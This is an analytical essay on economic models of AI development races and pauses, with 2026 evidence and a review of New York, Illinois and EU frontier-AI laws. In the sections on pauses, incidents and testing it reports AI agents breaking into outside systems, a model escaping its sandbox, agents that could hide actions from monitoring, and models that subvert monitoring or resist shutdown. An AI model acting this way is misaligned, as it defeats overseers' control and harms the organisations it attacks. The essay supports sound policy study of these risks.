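Firms may learn only slowly that a rival has stopped. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped loses ground while the risk continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the news is slow enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium even though both firms would be better off stopping at once.

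In the numerical example, the hazard is constant and the average time to disaster in an endless race is one unit. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. A delay that long is hard to imagine, so slow news alone is not much of an obstacle in this example. The threshold is so high because a mutual stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race.

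Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks that its rival may be the kind that never stops, whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average news delay of two units, the possibilities are:

| Confidence that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Either both stop at once or both race |
| Above about 17% | Stopping first pays if the rival is likely to hold out, so endless racing becomes less likely as confidence rises |

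Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make an agreement to stop harder to sustain. Two firms that have agreed to stop on the same day are each tempted to carry on until they have confirmed that the other has stopped, and they lose less by doing so when news arrives faster. At a confidence of about 8%, cutting the average delay in news from 2.5 units to 1 rules out the agreement. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units.

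A regulator that could enforce the same stopping date on both firms would remove the need to check first. A regulator without that power might do harm by only partly improving monitoring.

### What if firms can slow down and speed up again?

Real laboratories can resume work after a pause, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, allows for this by letting firms choose any speed from zero to full at every moment. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capabilities are above this threshold, so the risk continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

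Two firms that race have profits growing at α − β. If they keep pace with safety instead, their profits grow at g × (α − β), without any risk. When the hazard above the threshold is constant, pacing is better for both firms if

λ > (1 − g) × (α − β).

Racing stops being an equilibrium when λ exceeds (1 − g) × α. A firm that is ahead then gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. With the profit rates used earlier and safety advancing at half speed, the two limits are 12.5% and 25% a year. When λ is below 12.5%, firms race and earn more by doing so. Between the limits, racing and pacing are both stable, and firms face a coordination game. Above 25%, racing is no longer stable.

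Firms that start level with the safety threshold can therefore sustain pacing whenever it is more profitable than racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, they continue well past the point that is best for both. The difference comes from reversibility. A firm that can restart can threaten to do so if its rival breaks away, which deters the rival.

Timing can change the problem a regulator has to solve. With a hazard of 20% a year and a discount rate of 30%, both firms prefer pacing at the start, so a regulator would only have to get them to trust each other. The payoff formulas imply that after 15 months of racing, the firms would be so far above the safety threshold that a pause would have to last another 15 months. Even a joint pause would then be worth less to them than racing on, so a regulator who had waited would have to force both firms to pause.

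Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. At a hazard of 8% a year, pacing is an equilibrium if safety advances at 80% of full speed, but not at half speed. Early spending on safety research could therefore make firms willing to accept an agreement they would refuse today. However, Fudenberg and Koh treat safety progress as given, so the firms in their model cannot fund it themselves.

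Secrecy undermines this restraint, though firms can tolerate more of it when the danger is greater. With the same numbers and a hazard of 20% a year, firms will still keep pace with safety if rivals see a new model up to about 4.5 years late. At 14%, the delay can be only up to eight months. Where the risk barely justifies pacing, firms need to see each other's progress almost as it happens.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to disclosure, for example by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. In their model, a shorter lag never hurts, because each firm knows that its rival responds rationally. Faster news does harm in *Racing to Ruin* only when firms doubt their rivals' rationality. Hidden systems also pose no risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model until the firm deploys them. If an internal system could cause a disaster before deployment,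 outsiders would have another reason to want early access.

Fudenberg and Koh count only profits in both papers. At a hazard below 12.5%, a race that is good for the firms may still be bad for everyone else, and no amount of transparency would lead the firms to slow down.

### Is an early pause worth more than a late one?

A pause protects people only if somebody uses the time for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when a single laboratory with no rival should stop development to do that research. Development covers the same stages as in Gan's model of competing laboratories. At full speed it takes 18 months, a figure also taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and again carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

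The hazard in any month is

(state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S).

State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability, and step hazard comes from moving to a stronger one. Each addition of 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves both hazards. A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues.

One more month of pause then reduces the total hazard by

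knowledge gained in the month × hazard still to come − hazard of standing still.

At the start, a month of safety research at its usual level adds 0.086 to knowledge. The remaining hazard totals 1.386, which corresponds to the 75% risk, and standing still for the month adds only 0.002 to it. The month is therefore worth about 0.117 (0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002). The value of such a month falls over time and becomes negative just before month 16, when the existing system is so dangerous that waiting adds more risk than new knowledge can remove from the little development left.

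Capability takes 15 months to reach its halfway point, and three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the three months that remain. A law that took effect at the halfway point would leave regulators about three months to apply it, and almost no time in which a pause would still help.

A later pause can be better if stronger AI makes safety research more productive, a possibility that a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom allows for. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves computing power from its capability researchers to safety research. The last two columns show the remaining risk of catastrophe, which was originally 75%.

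| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that still applies to the final system | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research becomes much more productive and early findings also go out of date. Even then, a regulator that starts nine months too soon loses just three percentage points. One that starts too late loses far more, so being unsure of the best month is a reason to start early.

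This conclusion assumes that safety research works. Gan sets the productivity of that research to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a regime of safety checks, which the model represents as a year's pause, would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. The model therefore shows when pauses work best if that judgement is right, but not whether they work. Delay near the end also becomes more valuable if danger continues after the final system arrives, because the knowledge gained during the delay reduces risk throughout the period that follows.

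A pause can reduce the risk in this model even if safety research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing while the laboratory waits and the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. Under that assumption, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by about five percentage points, but one that begins after month 13 raises it. The benefit would shrink or disappear if moving very quickly were disproportionately dangerous, which is the usual objection to letting unused computing power pile up.

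### Can a regulator promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline?

A regulator could set a risk ceiling, a maximum hazard per month, instead of choosing a date. Development would then slow only when it became too dangerous. But a leading country may also want a deadline, a limit on how late each advance may arrive, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake it. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted.

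Gan works out whether a regulator can keep both promises, using a ceiling of 4.9% a month for three companies together and a maximum delay of 12 months:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve it 5.8 times.

2. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.

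3. Development may last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. The research therefore fits only if it is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

That condition is necessary but may not be enough, because the laboratory must also use some of its computing power to develop the system. Gan finds a plan that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety, then follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples in that year, development then takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. Between 57% and 69%, it is unknown whether any plan would work.

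Under the plan, customers would get no service from the laboratory for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If safety research is exactly as productive as assumed, a version with only seven and a half months of initial safety work would be enough, and customers would lose about 4%. Better evidence on how well safety research works would therefore let a regulator intervene less.

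If research is less productive than assumed, a ceiling keeps the danger down but lengthens the delay, to 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter. A pause of fixed length still ends on schedule, but the risk grows. Koh and Sanguanmoo, whose result Gan cites, study uncertainty about how society will learn of the dangers. They find that a speed limit that adapts to what people learn gives the best worst-case guarantee.

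A monthly ceiling can also sound safer than it is. If the hazard stayed at 4.9% a month for all 30 months, the total risk of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The plan that starts with a year of safety work stays far below the ceiling most of the time, so its total risk is 8% at the lowest productivity for which it is guaranteed to work.

The ceiling may also limit when a pause can start. At full speed, the laboratory exceeds the 4.9% monthly ceiling from month 13, so a pause that starts later cannot prevent a breach. A pause may also start too early. In the last case in the table above, with a looser ceiling of 15% a month, a 12-month pause satisfies the ceiling only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8, a window of about ten weeks. Research done during an earlier pause would be too unproductive and too outdated to protect the final systems.

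### Why do the models recommend different speeds?

In Gan's model of competing laboratories, three racing laboratories finish in 18 months, while a common rule that served their joint interests would extend development to 69 months. The laboratories race mainly because of the prize. At the racing pace, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and neglect of harm to rivals would explain skipping that month only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075, so competition for the prize must account for the rest.

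The size of that effect depends on the assumed danger. Removing only the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule when the full-speed risk is 75%, and 69% of it when the full-speed risk is 25%. If development takes less than about 13 months, or the full-speed risk is below about 12%, laboratories in the model never choose the assumed racing pace, however strong the competition. The explanation therefore doesn't cover the fastest races, in which a regulator would have the least time.

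Each laboratory also picks a single share of computing power for the whole period, so the model gives a best average pace and cannot rank early rules against late ones. The four papers differ in several such choices:

| Model | What developers can change | Danger once development stops | Safety during a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop, once and for all | None | No longer needed |
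| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Their speed, at any time | Lasts until safety catches up | Improves at a fixed rate |
| Gan, on risk ceilings | Nothing, since the regulator decides | Falls as knowledge grows | Improves at an unknown rate |
| Gan, on competing laboratories | One research share for the whole race | Falls as knowledge grows | Improves at a known rate |

Gan's two papers conflict most directly. The common rule for laboratories in one would delay the final system by 51 months, but the deadline in the other allows a delay of only 12. The rule can be that slow because no foreign rival is outside it. A government that expects a foreign rival to catch up within a year could not adopt the 69-month pace alone, however well it controlled its own companies. It would have to either bring the rival into the agreement or fit as much safety research as possible into that year, which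 favours starting at once.

None of the four papers estimates the hazard from data, so the timings they give in months and years are only illustrative. Their reasons for acting early are more robust. Existing systems may stay dangerous after development stops, safety research takes time to pay off, and firms that would accept a joint pause now may refuse one later. Waiting makes sense only if safety research improves a great deal as AI advances and the regulator can act within weeks when needed.

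## Can a regulator tell which kind of race it is in?

To follow the race model's advice, a regulator has to know how long the race will last, how large the prize is compared with sales along the way, and how much time developers save by skipping precautions. It also has to know how likely unsafe work is to end in disaster or be discovered. Han concedes that a regulator that knew the timescale would still have to estimate the risk and the gain from taking it. By the end of 2026, company accounts, training pauses and security incidents offered some evidence on each of these quantities, though nobody had gathered it for this purpose.

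### How long will the race last?

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ by decades. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, which Gan uses, the last stages of development take 18 months. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The median for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, is 2047.

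The two forecasts measure different things. The scenario's 18 months begin only when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering, while the institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both forecasts could be right if AI takes a long time to reach the scenario's starting point and then advances quickly. A regulator would still have to decide whether to count the period before that point as part of the race.

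The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a round. It could be a training run, a product release or a year, and the model gives no reason to prefer one. The choice matters little for classifying a race as short or long, because that depends on how the prize compares with the total revenue from sales before the finish.

### How does the prize compare with sales?

Leading laboratories already sell a great deal, but the amounts are uncertain, even though current sales should be the easiest of these quantities to establish. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had annualized revenue of $81 billion in October 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports about $50 billion for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, unchanged in two months, although Axios had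 reported nearly $70 billion in September. The two companies also count revenue differently.

The prize is much harder to value. Investors' valuations give a rough guide. Anthropic was worth nearly $1.8 trillion when it went public in November, or about 22 times its annual revenue, but much of that value must reflect expected profits from ordinary sales, which it could earn without winning anything. The next table therefore shows the calculated dilemma zone for each combination of two assumptions about the prize and two race lengths, 18 months and the 24 years to 2050. In every case, sales stay at their current rate, nobody detects unsafe work, and the market, safety costs and speed advantage of 1.5 are the same as in the standard example.

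| | 18-month race | 24-year race |
|---|---|---|
| All of the market value is the prize | 34–76% | 40–61% |
| A tenth of the market value is the prize | 39–66% | None |

In the last case, conditional safety spreads when the risk is above 34%, but mutual safety is better only when it is above 48%, so under the model a regulator should promote risk-taking between those figures. This result requires both a distant finish and a small prize, and conditionally safe developers must also be able to retaliate without risking a disaster of their own. In the other three cases, a regulator who put the risk at 50% should promote safety.

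Constant sales are unrealistic over 24 years. Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). Faster growth would make the race longer in the model's sense, unless the prize grew too.

Profits give a different impression from revenue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Anthropic's was $567 million, but the company has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, about 11 years of revenue at the October rate. In the standard example, by contrast, two safe developers keep half their revenue after paying for precautions. Companies that lose money on today's sales must be counting on something later, but their accounts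 don't show whether that is a prize for winning or a much larger market.

The lead has also changed hands without ending the contest. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026 (The Irish Times, *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing*, 2026), and OpenAI then regained momentum with new models and price cuts. This looks more like a market with several sellers than a race that one company wins. A later system could still bring a lasting advantage, though no product has done so yet.

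### What do the training pauses show about speed?

To measure the speed advantage directly, a laboratory would have to build the same system twice, once with precautions and once without. The pauses of 2026 are a poor substitute, but their dates show some of the delay that caution causes.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a shorter time, stopping in September and resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

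If a new model normally takes six months, a six-week delay lengthens the work from 26 weeks to 32, so a rival that did not stop would be 1.23 times as fast. The table repeats this calculation for other cases and applies the short-race formulas.

| Delay | Normal development time | Implied speed advantage | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 6 months | 1.06 | 6–69% |
| 6 weeks | 1 year | 1.12 | 10–70% |
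| 6 weeks | 6 months | 1.23 | 19–73% |

All three figures are well below the 1.5 of the standard example, and they would bring many low-risk races into the dilemma zone. They probably understate the speed advantage, because both companies were already spending time and staff on safety before they paused. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. That also slows development, but outsiders can't calculate by how much from the announcement. But Amodei says that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time.

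The two pauses also had different causes. Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, so those six weeks were time spent on caution. OpenAI stopped after a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet, and spent 11 days finding and repairing weaknesses. That pause is better seen as a delay caused by insufficient caution. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes an earlier pause in August, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. If lapses regularly force developers to stop, unsafe work is slower than it looks at the start, and its speed advantage in the model should be smaller.

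Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A laboratory with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it but stay ahead, while one with a lead of less than six weeks could be overtaken. Amodei has inside knowledge of the industry, but he runs one of the competitors and wants laws that would bind the others, so his estimate of the gap needs independent support.

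### How dangerous is unsafe work?

In the race model, a developer that has a disaster loses all its gains. No leading laboratory suffered such a loss in 2026, but there were many smaller failures. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers. Less than four months after disclosing its own cases, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest public offering on record.

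The survival of four developers after their incidents is very little evidence that disaster is unlikely. Suppose, generously, that each had completed a race working unsafely and that their fates were independent. If the true probability of disaster were 53%, all four would still escape ruin about one time in 20. By the usual 5% standard, their survival would therefore rule out only probabilities above 53%, so the true probability could still lie in the innovation zone or much of the dilemma zone. In fact, none of them has finished the race, and the systems that could ruin a developer may not exist yet.

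It is also unclear whether these incidents count as unsafe work. At least the Google and Meta cases arose during tests of the models' hacking abilities, and Anthropic found its own by reviewing evaluation runs. Safe developers never cause a disaster in the race model, but in these cases attempts to measure a danger helped cause it, because the testers had not isolated the systems properly. A company that tests more may both have and discover more incidents, so a regulator cannot rank developers' safety by counting incidents.

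Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that Anthropic's prospectus mentions models that might resist shutdown or conceal information. A prospectus has to warn investors of what could go wrong, but these warnings give no probabilities, so companies' own warnings do not provide the number a regulator is missing.

Saini and Wang also report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called even a 10% risk of human extinction from AI by the end of the decade "unacceptable". If a regulator entered that 10% in the race model as the disaster probability, with a speed advantage of 1.5, the race would fall in the innovation zone, where the advice is to leave developers alone. The two judgements conflict because the model counts only the gains developers would lose and omits the larger loss that extinction would bring to everyone else.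 A regulator who takes a risk estimate from public debate therefore has to check whose losses it covers.

### How often does unsafe work come to light?

Several of the 2026 incidents became public late. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that its system had broken into three companies in May. Anthropic identified its three cases only after reviewing 141,000 test runs. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company noticed the intrusion first, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility about a week later. The research organisation Transluce found attempts to break into a Canadian government website but could not confidently say whose agents had made them.

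Estimating the probability of detection requires knowing how many cases went unnoticed, which can't be worked out from the known incidents. They do suggest that the number may be large. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a review that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face attack led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

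The missing definition of a round is a bigger problem here than it was for the horizon. If each of Anthropic's three breaches came from a single test run, and each run counts as a round, the probability of a breach per round was about one in 47,000. If the whole set of runs counts as one round, the probability was 1. A model would produce completely different results depending on which figure was used.

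The consequences of detection are easier to observe, and they look milder than the loss of a round's income that the race model assumes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the quarter when it acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic's rose by about 47% in the quarter of its own disclosure. Sales might have grown faster without the incidents, but customers plainly did not abandon either company.

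This changes little in a short race, but in a long race it undermines the argument that detection makes developers too cautious, because that argument assumes customers leave a developer that is caught. If they stay, the dilemma zone between always safe and always unsafe developers is roughly 50% to 64%, the same as with no detection.

### How much do the missing numbers change the advice?

The short-race thresholds depend only on the speed advantage, but they are sensitive to it. The next table uses these thresholds to show what Han and colleagues advise at particular levels of risk.

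| Disaster probability | Speed advantage 1.1 | Speed advantage 1.5 | Speed advantage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Allow risk | Allow risk | Allow risk |
| 20% | Require safety | Allow risk | Allow risk |
| 50% | Require safety | Require safety | Allow risk |
| 68% | Require safety | Require safety | Require safety |
| 75% | No rule needed | Require safety | Require safety |
| 85% | No rule needed | No rule needed | Require safety |

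The dilemma zones for the three speed advantages overlap only at risks between 67% and 70%, so a regulator that waited until a rule was right at all three speeds would almost never act. At a risk of 50%, it would hold back because the speed advantage might be 3, even if the pauses made an advantage near 1.2 look far more likely.

"No rule needed" also assumes that developers are not stuck in unsafe work, as they can be even at a 90% risk.

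### Deciding without knowing the race

Han and colleagues warn that "blindly imposing regulations may not have the anticipated effect", and say it is essential to know the risk and speed of a short race. Their article for The Conversation adds that one rule for all races would lead to some outcomes far from ideal. Both statements are true in the model. But a regulator who makes no rule is also choosing without knowing which kind of race it is, and can compare the payoffs to see whether wrongly making a rule or wrongly making none would be worse.

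Take the standard short race with a speed advantage of 1.5 and no detection, and suppose that the disaster probability is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. Left alone, developers work unsafely in both cases. These are their calculated payoffs per round:

| | Risk is 20% | Risk is 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unsafe | 61.6 | 30.8 | 46.2 |
| All safe | 51 | 51 | 51 |

Requiring safety is the better choice, despite a 50% chance that it is over-regulation. An unnecessary rule lowers each developer's payoff by 10.6 per round, while the lack of a needed rule lowers it by 20.2. The rule is therefore worthwhile when the chance of the higher risk exceeds 34%. Below that, the warning against acting blindly holds. If the chance were only 20%, for example, developers would average 55.4 without a rule, more than with one.

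A regulator in this position needs only the average estimate of the risk, not the whole range, because the unsafe payoff falls in a straight line as the risk rises. Safety should be compulsory when that average is above the collective threshold, which by coincidence is also about 34% here. A panel of experts who disagreed widely could therefore still give usable advice.

The shortcut fails if the risk might be high enough that developers would become safe without a rule. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 90%. The average is 55%, far above the threshold. If developers would work safely at 90%, leaving them alone would be worth 56.3 on average, more than the 51 from a rule, because they would take the risk only when it was worth taking. But if they would stay unsafe out of habit or distrust, leaving them alone would be worth only about 34.7. Knowing how developers behave now is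 then more useful to the regulator than a better estimate of the risk.

A regulator can have reason to require safety even without knowing how long the race will last. At a 40% risk, a safety rule raises payoffs in the standard 100-round race from 46.2 to 51. In a million-round race, developers would get higher payoffs if they all worked unsafely, but the model with conditional safety predicts that most would work safely even without a rule, so the rule would lower their payoffs only slightly.

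Other assumptions in the example favour leaving developers alone. With a speed advantage of 1.1, closer to what the pauses suggest, two unsafe developers would get 45.6 each at a 20% risk, so a rule would be better at both risk levels. The same is true at a speed advantage of 1.5 if total payoffs matter and finishing early has no value of its own. Counting harm to outsiders also lowers the break-even point, which would fall from 34% to about 1% if the harm from a disaster, for each unsafe developer, equalled a safe developer's half of the prize.

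### What would better information be worth?

A regulator who knew the true risk would require safety when it is 60% and allow unsafe work when it is 20%. Developers would then average 56.3 per round, 5.3 more than under a rule that always applies. In this example, regulating without knowing the risk therefore loses developers about a tenth of their payoff, which is also the most that any investigation of the risk could be worth to them.

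Real tests make mistakes, so they are worth less. If a test identified the right level of risk 80% of the time and the regulator lifted the rule whenever the result was "low", the gain would fall from 5.3 to about 2.2. A test that was right less than about 66% of the time would be worth nothing, because even after a "low" result the chance of the higher risk would be above 34% and the regulator should keep the rule.

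It is doubtful that current tests of AI systems are that reliable. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic states in its prospectus that it has documented cases in which its models "manipulate or subvert" monitoring. If a system behaves well only while it is being watched, reassuring results are less reliable than alarming ones. Suppose half of all systems were dangerous, and a test passed every low-risk system but also half of the dangerous ones. It would be right 75% of the time, which is above 66%, yet a third of the systems it passed would be dangerous. Developers would then gain almost nothing from lifting the rule after a pass, and any appreciable harm to outsiders would be a reason to keep it.

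## How do real rules and pledges compare with the models' advice?

The modellers' advice to policymakers is mainly about time. In the 2020 paper, Han and colleagues suggest that the European Union's risk-based approach, which ties an AI system's legal duties to the harm it could do, should also consider how much time is left in the race. Han wrote in 2023 that effective governance first requires "a clear understanding about the timescale of the race". In The Conversation, the researchers wrote that "AI marathons" need rules less urgently than "AI sprints", and that regulating marathons in their simulation kept them from reaching their potential. The model has a fixed horizon, so the advice about time left goes beyond what it shows.

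There is no public evidence that a regulator has used the model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) took its final form from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which opens with ten legislative findings. None mentions a race between developers, and they mention competition only once, as something that transparency can advance.

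### Who has to follow the rules?

New York and Illinois use the same two triggers, training compute and developer revenue. New York's definitions match almost word for word those in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as passed by the Illinois Senate. Both texts define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

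Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

Neither trigger measures the length of the race, the prize or the speed advantage, and the revenue test may exempt the wrong companies. A company that sold nothing and worked only towards a superintelligence would be in the shortest race in the model's sense, but it would not need a framework or, in Illinois, an audit. The test also exempts small companies that are behind, which may be the first to neglect safety in an unequal race.

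The test also relies on the previous year's revenue. If a company's revenue for the year passes $500 million in March 2028, the company becomes a large developer in January 2029. Its duty in Illinois to hire an auditor begins 90 days later, about 13 months after it passed the threshold, which is most of an 18-month race.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, whatever their revenue. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

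A separate part of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help to select job applicants. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, which is the risk-based approach that Han and colleagues wanted to supplement. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and these dates are the same for every race.

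### Which quantities in the model do the laws change?

| Law | Detection | Cost of unsafe work | Speed or access to the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Incident reports, official evaluations | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| New York | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No direct effect |
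| Illinois | As in New York, plus annual audits | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No direct effect |

The state laws mainly raise the chance of detection. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from systems they use internally. The Illinois law protects employees who report dangers, which could expose unsafe work before an incident occurs.

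However, the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury after a loss of control or the theft of a model, and harm from a catastrophe. The only other case is a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in an evaluation designed to provoke it. No deaths have been reported from the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, so under this definition OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the test for deception. The reporting duty might not have covered most of the break-ins of 2026.

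Audits could find more. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's annual audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties, including following its own framework, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

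That last condition stops a company from paying only for a clean audit. It probably also stops the company from withholding the fee when the auditor misses a breach, though Bova and colleagues recommend something close to that. In their model, a careless auditor earns more than a careful one when the fee is flat. The lead auditor must sign the report, so auditors have a reputation to protect, but they also have a reason to please the company that may hire them again next year.

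Fines are the weakest part of the state laws. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI's reported annualized revenue is about $50 billion, so $3 million is roughly half an hour of sales. Even if detection were certain, a $3 million fine would deter only breaches that each saved the company less than that.

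For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be about $1.5 billion, or 500 times as much. That is still small compared with the prize in the standard short race. At a disaster probability of 60%, a developer with a safe rival gains 10 units per round by cutting corners, five times its market revenue of 2 when both are safe.

Neither state makes a developer wait before releasing a model, because a company may publish the required facts about it on the day of release. Illinois forbids a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day.

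Only the Commission's power to keep a model off the market could take away part of the prize. In their paper on voluntary commitments, Han and colleagues point to the vaccine race as an example of such control, since a developer earns the large profit only after the authorities have approved its product. The winner of an AI race can usually deploy without prior approval.

Such an approval would not have to be very strict. An unsafe developer refused approval would lose the whole prize, as it does when caught under a well-enforced pledge, so the chance of refusal would only need to match the chance of being caught that makes the pledge work. At a disaster probability of 60%, refusing about 17% of unsafe systems would be enough to deter unsafe work if rivals were safe. An authority could therefore miss many unsafe systems and still deter unsafe work, while a $3 million fine could not do so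 even with perfect detection.

### Would the rules arrive in time?

Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, reports in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that disclosure statements and whistleblower protection begin in January 2027, and frameworks and audits in January 2028. The governor signed the law in July 2026, so audits begin about 18 months later, which is as long as the whole race in the scenario that Gan uses.

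If an 18-month race began in December 2026, it would end around June 2028. By then the duty to hire an auditor would have been in force for about five months, and there might be no published audit yet. The EU's rules for high-risk products would not apply for another two months. New York's law would have been in force for most of the race, though with no audits and small fines.

The audit dates may still be reasonable, since auditors need time to learn the work and a year's delay hardly matters if the race lasts until 2050. But the laws have no provision for bringing the audits forward if progress suddenly speeds up, and the modellers' advice about timescales would call for one.

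### A legal duty to make a promise

The state laws are close to the commitment model, in which only developers that break a pledge face a sanction. A large developer must publish a framework, but it chooses most of the content. The New York text requires it to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reduces the risks, without fixing the thresholds or the acceptable level of risk. A developer that then fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty.

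A company can therefore comply by promising little. This resembles the freedom to refuse the pledge in the commitment model. It also gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break. The model has no such incentive because it has only one pledge, with fixed content.

Two other differences matter more in a short race. The model's pledge takes effect only if both developers accept it, while a framework binds a company whatever its rivals have promised. The pledge also lasts for the whole race, but a company can change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A developer that wanted to cut corners could therefore rewrite its framework instead of breaking it, and its rivals might not find out until a month later, when the lead that decides a short race already exists.

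### Do the companies' own pledges work like the model's?

Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, its statement of how it will manage dangerous capabilities, does not commit the company to pausing unless it has a significant lead over competitors. This is similar to conditional safety, because the company avoids being cautious alone while a rival overtakes it. But Anthropic's condition depends on its rival's position in the race, while a conditionally safe developer responds to its rival's behaviour.

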